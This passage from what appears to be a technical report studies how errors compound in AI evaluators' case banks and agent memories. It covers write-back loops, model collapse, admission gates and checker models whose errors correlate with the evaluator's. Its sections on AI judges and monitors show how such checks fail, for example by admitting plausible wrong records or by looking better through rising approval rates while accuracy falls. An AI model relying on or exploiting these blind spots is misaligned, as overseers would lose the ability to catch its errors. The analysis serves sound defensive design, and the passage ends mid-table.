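up to a maximum of 1. Out of 100 new answers, 100e are wrong, and the agent accepts a share ℓ of those. It also accepts a share s of the 100(1 − e) right ones. The wrong share among newly trusted attempts is therefore

q(p) = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s).

When q(p) is above p, the new attempts are worse than the bank and the wrong share rises. When q(p) is below p, it falls. It stays put at a fixed point, where q(p) = p. Substituting e₀ + κp for e and clearing the fraction gives

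κ(ℓ − s)p² + (e₀(ℓ − s) + s − κℓ)p − e₀ℓ = 0.

Asadolahi and colleagues ran the agent on 1,534 questions and measured e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. With these values the equation becomes

−0.0532p² + 0.5664p − 0.2432 = 0,

and its only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.45. Repeating the calculation from a clean bank shows how the wrong share gets there. The first round gives q(0) = 0.28. Putting 0.28 back in gives 0.39, and the next rounds give 0.43 and 0.44. Without feedback (κ = 0), the wrong share would stay at 0.28. The observed figure was 0.42.

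The fixed point is stable if small disturbances shrink. Suppose a run of bad luck pushes the wrong share 10 points above 0.45. The slope of q at that point is

κℓs / (e(ℓ − s) + s)² ≈ 0.38,

so one round later the excess is about 4 points, and after another round it is between 1 and 2. A slope above 1 would make the excess grow instead.

The obvious way to break this stability is to make the agent rely more on its precedents. The table varies κ and holds the other three values fixed.

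| κ | Long-run wrong share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.38 (measured) | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.68 | 1.00 |

At κ = 0.68, e₀ + κ equals 1, so the agent is always wrong when all its precedents are wrong. With the values Asadolahi and colleagues measured, the slope is still only about 0.8 when the fixed point reaches 1. The wrong share would therefore climb steadily with κ, without a sudden tipping point, although they describe takeover as a loss of stability.

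Their agent fell short of that. When all its precedents were wrong, it erred 61% of the time, below even the 70% that the straight line predicts.

### Comparison with an agent that has no memory

The close match between 0.45 and 0.42 is weaker evidence of compounding than it appears, because of another result from the same experiment. The agent with a memory got 46.0% of the questions wrong, and an otherwise identical agent without one got 47.6% wrong. If the same self-grading had filtered the second agent's answers, about 43% of the accepted ones would have been wrong. The observed 42% was no higher, so errors did not compound.

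The apparent conflict arises because 0.32 is the error rate with clean precedents, so it already includes the benefit of good precedents. The loop removed most of that benefit but left the agent no worse off than it would have been without memory. Similarly, an operator's case bank could grow without doing net harm, yet lose much of the benefit that sound precedents would have brought.

The value of κ may also overstate how far bad precedents mislead the agent. Similar questions are often hard for the same reason, so an agent that failed on a question's neighbors might have failed on that question anyway. The researchers found a similar slope among simple, moderate and challenging questions, so difficulty level alone doesn't explain the link. But when they recalculated κ over the eight nearest attempts instead of four, it rose from 0.38 to 0.44. The agent had seen only four of those attempts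 and can't have been misled by the rest, so part of the link probably reflects shared difficulty.

An intervention by Asadolahi and colleagues gives better evidence that stored errors do harm. When they withdrew trust from stored queries with visible faults, such as crashing or returning nothing, average accuracy over two orderings of the questions rose from 54.0% to 56.9%.

### Stores that end nearly clean or nearly all wrong

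In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler loop and found a different pattern. Each store began with ten records about an invented fact, such as a figure of 68.91 million for a made-up company called Baldrix Holdings. In the main experiment, nine of the ten records gave a figure with one wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, software picked eight records at random, a model used them to answer a plain question, and its answer was added to the store without changing or removing earlier records.

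Five open models did this 44 times each. Of the 220 runs, 39 ended with at most 31% false records, 173 ended with at least 51%, and only 8 ended in between. The researchers had taken those boundaries from 15 earlier runs, none of which ended between them. The average share of false records was 16% in the low group and 95% in the high group.

Two runs of Google's Gemma 3 27B show how this happens. In both, seven of the first eight records the model saw were false. In one run, it still gave the correct figure at the first step, did so in 148 of the 150 steps overall, and ended with 6.9% of the records false. In the other, it copied the false figure at the first step and never gave the correct one. That run ended with 99.4% of the records false, the highest share possible because one of the 160 records was true from the start.

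This pattern is not visible in the averages. The mean false share over all 220 runs was 79%, but only 18 runs ended within 10 points of that figure. In a separate test, Gemma began with one false record in ten, and 10 of its 20 runs still ended mostly false. The mean false share in that test was 46%, which falls in a range where no run ended.

### The copy function and its threshold

Chen and colleagues explain the two outcomes with what they call the copy function, γ(φ), the probability that a model outputs a false value when a fraction φ of the retrieved records contain one. They measured it by recording, at each step, how many of the eight retrieved records were false and whether the model's answer was false.

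The threshold for an error to spread follows from a short calculation. Suppose a small share f of the store is false and the model sees k records at a time. The chance that a false one is among them is about kf. If the model copies a lone false record with probability c, and never errs when all the records are true, then new records are false at a rate of kfc. The false share grows if kfc is greater than f, or

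c > 1/k.

When an evaluator sees eight records at a time, the copying rate above which an error spreads is 12.5%. If 1% of the store is false, about 8% of draws include a false record. If the evaluator copies a lone false record 20% of the time, about 1.6% of the records it writes are false, so the error spreads. If it copies one only 5% of the time, the figure is 0.4%, and the error's share of the store gradually shrinks. For an evaluator that sees five records at a time, the threshold is 20%.

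Copying also becomes more likely as false records fill the sample, so early chance differences between runs can grow. The researchers checked this with a simulated reader that gave a false answer 30% of the time regardless of the records. Of its 300 runs, 113 fell in the gap that was almost empty in the language models' runs. In 12 of the first 15 real runs, the direction of change after two steps predicted the outcome.

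This explanation is incomplete. Given the measured copying rates for four of the five models, the false share of a store that starts at 90% false should fall on average, yet most of those models' runs ended mostly false. The researchers tried several explanations for why so much depends on the first few steps, but their data refuted them.

Simulations that use the full copy function predict outcomes better than the average drift does. For every model, they came within 9 percentage points of the actual share of runs that ended mostly false. But this required measurements on many facts. A curve measured on only three invented facts predicted that 8.5% of Gemma's runs would end mostly false, but 68.2% did. An operator who tested an evaluator's copying on only a handful of requests could be just as badly misled.

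### Real facts, larger models and search by similarity

Invented facts make copying easier, because a model has no other source for a made-up company's figures. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 36 real facts about places and their capitals from Wikidata, an open database. Each false record named another real capital. In 353 of 360 runs, the false share rose or fell as the copying threshold predicted. The researchers measured copying during those same runs, so the result supports copying as the explanation but doesn't show that they could have forecast the outcomes.

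Prior knowledge reduced copying. When all the retrieved records were false, models copied them 71% of the time for the third of facts they knew least well, 41% for the third they knew best, and 100% for invented facts. By analogy, an evaluator may copy mistaken precedents less often on moral questions where it has a firm view than on close cases, but Chen and colleagues did not test moral questions.

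Larger models did no better with the invented facts. Their stores again began with nine false records in ten. The researchers had predicted that fewer than half of the runs would end mostly false, but 34 of 40 did, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of the 20 with GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced both. The result shows that a capable model can fail to recover from a very bad start, but a bank that people have filled with seed cases does not start that badly.

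All the results so far come from random draws, but a case bank searches by similarity. When the researchers switched to an embedding search, the share of runs ending mostly false fell from 0.533 to 0.033 for stores that began with one false record in ten, and rose from 0.933 to 1.000 for stores that began with nine in ten. The search returned the same eight records at nearly every step, so there was little random variation to move a store away from its starting majority.

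A real bank would probably fall between these two methods, because two parents rarely describe their situation in the same words, so the search will return a somewhat different set for each. In another test, the researchers kept some of the eight places fixed and filled the rest at random, starting each run with one false record in ten. With no places fixed, 45% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 35% with two fixed, 15% with four, 20% with six and 0% with all eight.

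For an operator, this is encouraging if sound seed cases already cover a question, but worrying if they don't, as with the AI companion transcripts, because the evaluator's first few verdicts then form the starting majority. The search can't correct a bad start because it compares the facts of the cases, not whether their labels are right. Chen and colleagues found that, with keyword search, records on the same topic tied in the ranking and the software put the oldest first. A default like this could keep showing the evaluator an early mistake indefinitely.

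The experiments followed one fact at a time, with one new record per step. The researchers make no claim about how often deployed systems behave this way.

### Model collapse and keeping the original data

The slower loop, in which a new evaluator learns from an old one's verdicts, has a closer parallel in model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when each generation of a model trains on the previous one's output. Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024. *Future of AI Models* (2025) explains that generated data contain too many of the most common values and too few of the rare ones, so rare patterns fade first. Verdicts about families might lose unusual facts that should change the answer, such as a parent's history of violence.

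The outcome depends on whether the older data is kept. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) summarizes the research so far as showing that quality declines without limit if each generation's output replaces the data before it, but that the decline is bounded if the original data and all later output stay in the training set. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a version of this in 2024 for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) describes their result as steady growth in error when data is replaced and error below a fixed level when it accumulates. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the result by showing that the error under replacement grows without limit with probability one.

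The simplest case is estimating an average. Suppose a first estimate comes from n real measurements and its error has variance V. Each later round generates n new values around the current estimate and then estimates again. Under replacement, every round adds a fresh error of variance V, so after 30 rounds the total is 31V. Under accumulation, the data from round t make up only 1/(t + 1) of the pool, so their random error adds just V/(t + 1)². The total is then

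V(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …),

which never exceeds (π²/6)V, or about 1.64V. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves a looser limit for a more general setting, where the error can reach at most 1 + π²/6, or about 2.64, times its starting value. The damage is bounded but real, because the error does eventually rise from one round to the next.

This protection relies on the new errors being random, so that they partly cancel out, but an evaluator's errors may all lean the same way. Suppose each round of verdicts is more permissive than the average of the existing pool by b. After 30 rounds, replacement would move the standard by 30b, while accumulation would move it by b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/31), or about 3b. This sum has no upper limit as rounds continue, so keeping the old cases slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

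Some agents rewrite a summary of their experience at every step, which is closer to replacement because the original records no longer guide the agent. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined one run of such an agent and found that wrong claims stayed in its memory even after it had seen evidence against them. A single run can't show how common this is, but it suggests caution about having a model condense a case bank into guidelines and then revise them repeatedly.

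### Seed cases in a growing bank

An append-only case bank keeps its seed cases as it grows. But while training draws on the whole dataset, the evaluator reads only a few precedents for each verdict. In the invented bank, the 200 seed cases make up 12% of all cases after 30 days. If the search picked five precedents at random, 53% of verdicts would include no seed case among their precedents. After a year of growth at the same pace, the figure would be 95%.

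*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, argues that even 1% real data in the training set changes the outcome compared with pure replacement. After a year, about 1% of the invented bank would be seed cases, but most judgments would include none of them. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* argues that when a statistical model first selects which variables to use, keeping the old data protects it only if the selection step also keeps the variables that matter. For a case bank, the search is the selection step. It might return a relevant seed case more often than chance, or the evaluator's own near-copies might crowd that case out. An operator could avoid the problem by reserving one or two of the five places for the nearest seed cases.

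The write-back model can show what dilution does to the wrong share. Suppose the operator stores every verdict, so that ℓ and s both equal 1. The fixed-point equation then reduces to p = e₀ + κp, which gives

p = e₀ / (1 − κ).

If the invented evaluator makes errors in 10% of cases when its precedents are clean, and κ is 0.38 as in the database experiment, the wrong share approaches 0.10/0.62, or about 16%. Starting from 200 correct seed cases, the wrong share of a bank with n cases is

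0.16 × (1 − (200/n)^0.62).

After 30 days, about 12% of the bank would be wrong, or roughly 200 cases, compared with 150 if stored errors had no influence. After a year, the wrong share would be about 15%. Starting with 2,000 seed cases would slow the rise, but the share would still approach 16%. These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast because the value of κ is borrowed.

New human verdicts do change the long-run level. If people supply a share h of the new cases and are always right by the chosen standard, the level becomes

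(1 − h)e₀ / (1 − (1 − h)κ).

Adding two panel verdicts a day to the evaluator's 50 would lower the error rate only from about 16% to 15%. If half of all new cases came from people, the rate would be about 6%. Both estimates assume that human verdicts arrive at random and have no more influence than the evaluator's. Chen and colleagues found that a fixed number of correct records helped more when added early, and an operator can also give human cases priority in the search.

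Dilution at least leaves the correct cases in the bank. Chen and colleagues tested four models on stores in which 90% of the records were false. A single draw of records led to the right answer 13% to 23% of the time. But over eight draws, the right answer appeared at least once for 63% to 75% of the questions. A reviewer who searched only the seed cases could likewise find a sound precedent that the evaluator rarely retrieves.

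### The assumption that separates the models

| Model | How new errors arise | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Write-back loop | Some errors occur even with clean precedents, and some answers are right even with bad ones | The wrong share settles at one intermediate level |
| Copying in an append-only store | The model has little to go on except the retrieved records | Most stores end near one extreme or the other |
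| Training on accumulated data | Each round adds random errors that don't lean in one direction | The error stays bounded if the original data remain in use |

In both models of stored cases, the share f of wrong cases in an append-only store of n cases changes by about (e(f) − f)/n with each new case, where e(f) is the chance that the new case is wrong. Their results differ because e(f) has a different shape in each. The database agent could examine the question and the database directly, so it was still right 39% of the time when all its precedents were wrong. Those correct answers kept entering the store and prevented wrong cases from taking over. A model answering questions about Baldrix Holdings had no such evidence, so it had no way to recover the truth once the retrieved records were all false.

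The append-only assumption also matters. Chen and colleagues note that if a memory's entries can be overwritten, its proportion of errors may level off because old entries no longer accumulate.

Like the database agent, an ethical evaluator reads the facts of each new case, and it can apply its written principles to them. For a typical request, this makes the share of wrong verdicts more likely to level off, though it would still be high wherever the evaluator's usual view differs from the panel's.

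Close calls could behave more like the invented facts. In the refund experiments by Yao and colleagues, the average label effect for DeepSeek was about 42 points. If approval rises in a straight line as the share of APPROVE labels grows, the slope is about 0.42, and the mix of verdicts would settle at an intermediate level. But in the Steam refund case, the decision followed the labels every time, and a set of near-copies of that case could stay at whichever extreme it reached first.

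In an ethical bank, therefore, the overall wrong share most plausibly levels off while the evaluator becomes locked into wrong verdicts on some narrow kinds of request. A reviewer can't detect this lock-in from the overall share. Suppose a bank covers 40 equally common kinds of request. If the evaluator is always wrong on 8 of them and always right on the rest, the wrong share is 20%, the same as if it were wrong one time in five on every kind. Conflicting verdicts would alert a reviewer only in the second case.

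An operator could look for lock-in by again running two copies of the bank, one starting with approvals on every near-copy of a certain kind of request and the other with refusals. If the approval rates converged, the evaluator's reading of the facts could overcome a bad start. If they stayed far apart, the first few verdicts on that question would be deciding the later ones.

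## Can another model catch the bad cases?

By running two copies of a bank, an operator can learn that early verdicts are deciding later ones, but not which verdicts are wrong. With 50 new verdicts a day, the cheapest way to look for mistakes is to have a second model check each one. The model could check a verdict at an admission gate, before it enters the bank, or later, when a search returns the stored case. Either check helps only if the second model notices mistakes that the evaluator missed.

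### Four rules for storing new records

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested such gates on three agents. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. AgentDriver predicts a car's path over the next three seconds. CIC-IoT Agent reads network traffic data and picks the type of attack from 34 categories. Each agent looked up one to four similar past tasks and used them as examples.

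The agents began with 100 or 180 records and worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks under each of four storage rules. The fixed bank added no new records, and another rule stored every attempt. The AI gate stored an attempt if a model judged it a success. The strict gate simulated a careful human reviewer with software that compared each attempt with the known answer, so its results show what a nearly perfect checker could achieve.

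| Storage rule | EHRAgent, correct (%) | AgentDriver, successful (%) | CIC-IoT Agent, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bank | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Store everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| AI gate | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Strict gate | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Storing everything gave the worst result for every agent, though only by a trivial margin for CIC-IoT Agent. The AI gate nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy, but AgentDriver did worse with the gate than with a bank that never grew.

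AgentDriver's two gates produced banks of almost the same size, 1,161 records with the AI gate and 1,178 with the strict one, so the 14-point difference in success must come from which attempts they stored. The AI judge's instructions were lenient. A path could pass if it headed roughly toward the goal, stayed on the drivable area and avoided collisions, even if it was far from the correct path.

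EHRAgent's AI gate was just the agent's own signal that it had finished. Judging by the size of the final bank, the gate admitted about 1,780 attempts, while the agent got only about 750 answers right in the whole run. So at most 42% of the admitted attempts were correct, yet accuracy still rose. One possible reason is that the agent runs its code and sees the result before it declares the task finished, so the gate may have kept out code that crashed. An ethical evaluator lacks this check because a wrong verdict doesn't produce an error message.

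Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed similar trends on the driving task with a fixed bank and a strict gate, but Xiong and colleagues did not test the AI gate with either model. A stronger judge might do better than the one that performed poorly on AgentDriver.

### Following close examples, including bad ones

The agent's output resembled the stored output more closely when the retrieved task was more similar to the new one. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. Like the label effect in the refund experiments, it should strengthen as the bank fills with near-copies.

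Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so this correlation alone doesn't prove that agents copy. A better test kept AgentDriver's retrieved examples the same but replaced each stored path with the correct one. Success was higher with the correct paths from the start, which shows that errors in the stored paths did harm. The gap then widened when the bank stored everything or used the AI gate. Correct examples may become more useful as they get closer to the new task, which could explain part of the widening. With the strict gate, the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own stored paths than with the correct ones.

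### When a weak judge also deletes

An operator could use the same checker to clean up the bank afterwards. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deleted a record once the agent had used it several times with poor average results. When the strict checker scored those results, deletion raised accuracy by 3.8 points for EHRAgent, 0.9 for AgentDriver and 4.3 for CIC-IoT Agent. When the AI checker scored them, EHRAgent gained 0.7 points, AgentDriver lost 3.0, and CIC-IoT Agent fell from 60.67% to 53.08%.

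A weak judge can do this damage because it rates each record by the answers that follow from it. If a sound record leads to correct answers that the judge mistakes for errors, the software deletes the record. A bad record survives if it leads to wrong answers that look plausible.

CIC-IoT Agent's bank ended up slightly larger with deletion (1,115 records) than without it (1,083). The judge must therefore have approved more of the agent's new answers, even though fewer of them were correct. An operator who watched only the approval rate would have thought the agent was improving.

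Deleting records the agent rarely used was safer. It shrank the same bank to 163 records and lowered accuracy by about one point. That rule suits repetitive network traffic better than moral cases, where a rarely used precedent may be the only one that addresses its question.

### Checkers that share the evaluator's mistakes

Asadolahi and colleagues give a more exact account of when a checker helps. Let U be 1 if a stored answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent gives its own answer a grade r, with error b = r − U, and the checker gives it a score V, with error ν = V − U. A useful checker's scores correlate strongly with U, and its errors don't correlate with b. They call this the Error-Independence Assumption.

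Suppose software corrects each grade by moving it a fraction α of the way toward the checker's score. The checker's error can be split into two parts,

ν = βb + η,

where βb repeats the agent's error and η has no correlation with it. The variance of the corrected grade's error is then

(1 − α(1 − β))² Var(b) + α² Var(η).

If β is 1 or more, the correction can't reduce this variance. Below 1, the best choice of α removes the share

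(1 − β)² Var(b) / ((1 − β)² Var(b) + Var(η)).

If Var(η) is a quarter of Var(b), the correction can remove 80% of the error variance at β = 0, 50% at β = 0.5, and only 4% at β = 0.9. Asadolahi and colleagues call error independence a necessary condition, but by their formula, a checker that shares some of the agent's mistakes can still help a little.

Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 300 factual questions and graded its own answers, but its grades had a correlation of only 0.22 with the truth. Several checkers then scored the same answers. The last column shows the correlation after each checker's scores were used to lower the grades of suspect answers.

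| Checker | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Correlation of its errors with Haiku's | Grades' correlation with the truth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, sampled again | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Haiku as an adversarial judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
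| Checker with retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The largest GPT-5.4 model judged better than the smaller ones but improved the grades only slightly. Even a combination of the three models, fitted to the correct answers, reached only 0.42 with the truth. The checker that could look things up did far better, but on a factual question a search may return the answer itself, in which case the checker is looking up the answer rather than giving a second opinion.

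The middle column needs some caution, because both judges' errors are measured against the same truth. Two judges who tossed coins would both overrate many wrong answers and underrate many right ones. If one answer in ten were right, their errors would have a correlation of 0.26 even though their verdicts were unrelated. Values near 0.3 are therefore weak evidence of shared blind spots.

The errors of the two strongest judges had a correlation of 0.69, and averaging all three judges did no better than using the best one. When all three agreed, they were correct only 21% of the time. That figure is low partly because few answers in this bank were right. Only 15 of the 144 answers that Haiku had marked as right actually were.

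### What agreement between two models is worth

Suppose the evaluator and a checker each get 10% of 1,500 yes-or-no verdicts wrong, and the bank admits a verdict only when they agree. If c is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong with probability

0.1 × 0.1 + c × 0.1 × 0.9.

| Correlation between errors (c) | Verdicts rejected | Wrong verdicts admitted | Wrong share of admitted verdicts |
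|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | 15 | 1.2% |
| 0.30 | 189 | 56 | 4.2% |
| 0.69 | 84 | 108 | 7.6% |

Without a checker, 150 wrong verdicts would enter the bank. An independent checker stops 135 of them, while a checker with a correlation of 0.69 stops only 42. The correlated checker also rejects far fewer verdicts, so an operator could easily mistake it for the better system.

Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't solve this. The average of n equally accurate judges whose errors have pairwise correlation c is as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. At c = 0.69, three judges are as reliable as 1.26 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above 1.45. The 0.69 comes from factual questions, and the correlation on moral cases could be higher or lower.

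### Faults that a program can detect

A checker can look for specific faults without judging the whole answer. In their experiment with the database agent, Asadolahi and colleagues used software that flagged a stored query if it crashed, timed out, gave different results when repeated, or returned nothing when the question called for an answer. The software also flagged a query that searched for a name missing from the question, since the agent had probably copied that name from a precedent.

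A flagged query stayed in memory but no longer counted as a success. The flags raised the agent's average accuracy from 54.0% to 56.9%. The gain was 1.9 points in one ordering of the questions (interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 points in the other (2.1 to 5.6).

The software missed many wrong queries, but 90% of the queries it flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of stored queries overall. If withdrawing a bad precedent has benefit g and withdrawing a good one does harm h, withdrawing flagged cases helps on average when the fraction of them that are bad is above h/(g + h). An operator might decide that losing the only sound case on AI companion transcripts does four times as much harm as removing a bad one does good. Flags on those cases would then have to be right more than 80% of the time.

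### Gates that compare new records with old ones

When there is no program to run, a gate might compare a new verdict with those already in the bank. Chen and colleagues tested a simple version in their append-only stores, where the gate admitted a record only if it agreed with the majority. When one record in ten was false at the start, the gate helped or made no difference for all five models. When nine in ten were false, it admitted the false answer and rejected the correction, and every model's store ended about 99% false. In 8 of the 15 comparison runs without the gate, the share of false records fell to 31% or less.

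So a majority gate is most useful in a case bank where sound seed cases already cover the question. On the AI companion transcripts, the evaluator's own first verdicts would form the majority, and the gate would block corrections to them. Chen and colleagues point out that some deployed gates use signals besides agreement, and they don't claim their result applies to those.

Another experiment seems to give the opposite result. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, ask a model five times how strongly a source supports a proposed memory, on a scale from 0 to 1, and store the memory if the average is at least 0.7. They tested this on sets of statements, exactly half of them false. In the false ones, a model had usually changed a single detail, such as the country someone had moved from.

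| Test material | False share without the gate | False share with the gate | True statements admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short generated texts | 50% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Long real conversations | 50% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Shorter real conversations | 50% | 36.7% | 93% |

The near-perfect first result comes from short, unambiguous texts, and Zhang and Li treat it as an upper limit. The figures for the shorter conversations imply that the gate admitted 22 of the 41 false statements. The figures for the long conversations imply that it rejected 35 of 50 false statements but also 21 of 50 true ones.

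This gate differs from the majority gate in what it compares a record with. For the generated texts, Zhang and Li gave the model the passage that each statement was supposed to come from. In the conversation tests, they put the correct facts into memory before the gate began work. Both arrangements supplied reliable evidence, as a store that starts out mostly true does. The gate tests only whether a statement fits that evidence, so it can't catch a mistake in the evidence itself.

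A gate of this kind could still be useful in a case bank for checking the stored facts. If the evaluator's summary gives the boy's age as seventeen but his mother wrote fifteen, the gate can catch the error by comparing the summary with her original message. It can't check the label in the same way, because her message doesn't show whether the assistant should help her.

### Marking which verdicts came from an AI

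An operator could also admit the evaluator's verdicts with a mark showing their source, and rely on later runs to discount them. Chen and colleagues tested such marks on five models. They predicted that, for at least four of the models, marks would reduce the number of runs in which a store that began with mostly false records stayed mostly false. This held for only two models, or three when they used a larger sample for comparison. The marks also did not reliably reduce copying, and they changed the outcome only when they carried information about which records were true.

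In those stores, a record's source was a poor indicator of whether it was true. Nine of the ten original records were false, so a model that distrusted its own later notes would have relied more on those false records.

Source marks should be more informative in a bank whose seed cases came from the panel. In the earlier illustration, about 200 of the 1,500 AI-labeled cases were wrong after 30 days, and none of the seed cases were. But all 1,500 would carry the same mark, including the 1,300 sound ones. Similarly, Asadolahi and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the grade can separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same grade. A mark specific to each case, such as whether the evaluator had reached the same verdict before it saw any precedents, would give later runs more information.

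### Deciding stored cases again

A checker can also review a case only when a search retrieves it. In Yao and colleagues' experiment on refunds and insurance claims, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Claude Haiku 5.5 decided retrieved cases again from their facts, and its answers replaced the stored labels. Each model either checked every retrieved case separately, or took a quick first look at all three and then checked only those it was unsure about or that closely matched the new request.

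The researchers reversed 25% of the stored labels. Their planned measure was how far DeepSeek's decisions on new requests moved toward any wrong labels it saw. The shift was 15.7 points with the stored labels. The four versions of the check reduced it by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of the planned 70%.

That measure also counted shifts caused by the checkers' own wrong answers. An unplanned analysis counted only shifts toward the reversed labels. By this measure, the check removed most of the distortion.

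| What DeepSeek saw with each precedent | Shift when reversed labels were random (points) | Shift when they were on the cases ranked highest by the search (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored label | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| No label | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Label decided again by a checker | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |

When the errors were random, hiding the labels worked about as well as checking them, and it needed no extra model calls. Checking worked better when the errors were in the cases most likely to come up.

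The checkers also disturbed some decisions when every stored label was correct. DeepSeek's decisions differed from its earlier ones 21.6% to 30.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% when the researchers repeated the test without any other change. The increase was clearly above zero for only one of the four versions.

These results probably overstate how well the method would check an evaluator's own verdicts. The researchers created the errors by reversing labels, so the errors were unrelated to how either model judges. Many of the stored cases were also ones DeepSeek had decided the same way twice, and the researchers had used its answer as the correct label. In a real bank, wrong labels would come from the evaluator's judgment. If the evaluator wrongly approves merely curious parents 90% of the time, deciding those cases again will produce the wrong label 90% of the time.

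A checker that decides the stored case again could still correct errors that the evaluator made only because of a bad precedent. It sees the facts of the case without the precedents, so it should not repeat those errors. Correcting them would bring the error rate back toward the evaluator's unaided rate and limit compounding.

Having a model re-judge every AI-labeled precedent would also remove much of the reason for storing verdicts. The stored labels would have no effect, and the evaluator would be shown its own current opinion on five similar cases. The operator should exempt the seed cases, because a checker that overwrote their labels would replace the panel's judgment with its own.

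### Outside evidence for a moral verdict

Asadolahi and colleagues list signals that can reveal errors in several fields without an answer key, such as code that fails to compile, a citation that doesn't support its claim, or mismatched units in a calculation. They list none for moral judgment. They suggest looking for information that is connected to how the first model reached its answer only through the truth. Some partial substitutes for such signals could meet that description for parts of a moral verdict.

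The facts behind the verdict are the easiest part to check. If the evaluator approves the mother's request because the law lets parents read a minor's messages, a checker can look up the law where she lives. If the claim is false, the verdict could still be right, but not for the reason the evaluator gave.

A checker can also change details that shouldn't matter. Suppose the panel has agreed that the sex of the parent and child makes no difference. The operator could resubmit the mother's case with a father and a daughter. If the evaluator approves one version in 18 of 20 runs and the other in 5 of 20, the operator can tell without an answer key that it is treating like cases differently. The operator needs repeated runs because a single change of verdict could be chance. This test finds inconsistent judgments but misses consistent errors, so an evaluator that wrongly approved every merely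 curious parent would pass.

People decided the seed cases, so those are outside evidence too. Software could use Canavotto and Horty's formal model to flag a verdict that contradicts the seed cases, but only on questions the panel has already considered.

New facts about a case could reveal more than a second opinion on the same facts. A second model that reads the mother's account is missing the same information as the first. If the operator could ask her whether her son had objected, her answer might change both models' verdicts. The operator often can't ask, because the evaluator is scoring a finished conversation for training.

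A different AI model may also be useful as a checker, but the operator would first have to measure how many of the evaluator's mistakes it shares. The seed cases allow a rough test, as long as the search never shows either model the case it is judging. An evaluator that is wrong on 10% of the 200 seed cases makes 20 known mistakes. If the checker makes the same mistake on 14 of them, the estimated overlap is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 85%. That estimate may not hold for the AI companion transcripts, which resemble none of the seed cases. The operator would need people to judge some of those transcripts before relying on the checker there.

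## Can overruling and versioning undo a stored mistake?

Suppose the panel looks again at the case of a father who was merely curious about his seventeen-year-old's messages, and decides that the evaluator was wrong to approve his request. The operator can quickly delete the case. But the evaluator may already have read it while judging other parents' requests, and any verdicts it influenced are still in the bank, guiding later verdicts.

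### How an error outlives its source

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a similar problem, which they call error reproduction, in agents that learn from their own work. Such an agent can store trajectories, which are full records of what it did and how the task turned out, and abstractions, which are the rules, summaries and skills it draws from those records. A wrong rule leads to a wrong action, which goes into the record. When the agent later looks for lessons in that record, it may write the same wrong rule again, even if somebody has deleted the original.

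A case bank could go wrong in the same way if the evaluator stored a rule with each verdict. Suppose it stores the rule that parents who pay for a phone may read the messages on it, and approves ten cases under that rule before a reviewer deletes it. The next time the evaluator summarizes its recent cases, it finds ten approvals in which the parent paid for the phone and writes the rule again.

The researchers break one such step into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that a new rule draws on records made with a suspect rule in view, α the chance that the new rule is then suspect too, and η the chance that the store admits it. The chance of all three is

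q × α × η.

With q = 0.4, α = 0.5 and η = 0.9, that is 18%. Deleting the old rule leaves the old records in place, so q doesn't fall to zero. The operator can lower q by withholding those records from the search, or lower η with a better admission gate. The formula describes a single step and doesn't imply that errors multiply over time.

An error can also return after it has been corrected. In the single agent run that Choi and colleagues examined, the agent's memory placed it in the bathroom when it was in the kitchen. A later update fixed this, but the recorded location then became wrong again, although the agent hadn't moved.

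### A memory that discards its rules

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores every trajectory and outcome but no rules. When a new task arrives, the agent finds up to five similar records. It can read them directly, or a model can write advice for the task, such as actions to copy from successes, a broader plan, or mistakes to avoid. A selector chooses among these options by how well each has worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call. The agent discards the advice after the task.

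The researchers tested this with three open models on text simulations of household chores, online shopping and elementary science. After ten rounds of 50 training tasks, Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9% of new tasks on average. An agent that kept only trajectories reached 53.5%, one that kept only abstractions 49.0%, and one that kept both 49.3%. Anti-Persistence also used slightly fewer model calls than the next lowest, about 9.3 per task against 9.5.

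Another comparison changed only what happened to the advice after the agent had used it.

| Model and tasks | Success with advice discarded (%) | Success with advice stored (%) |
|---|---|---|
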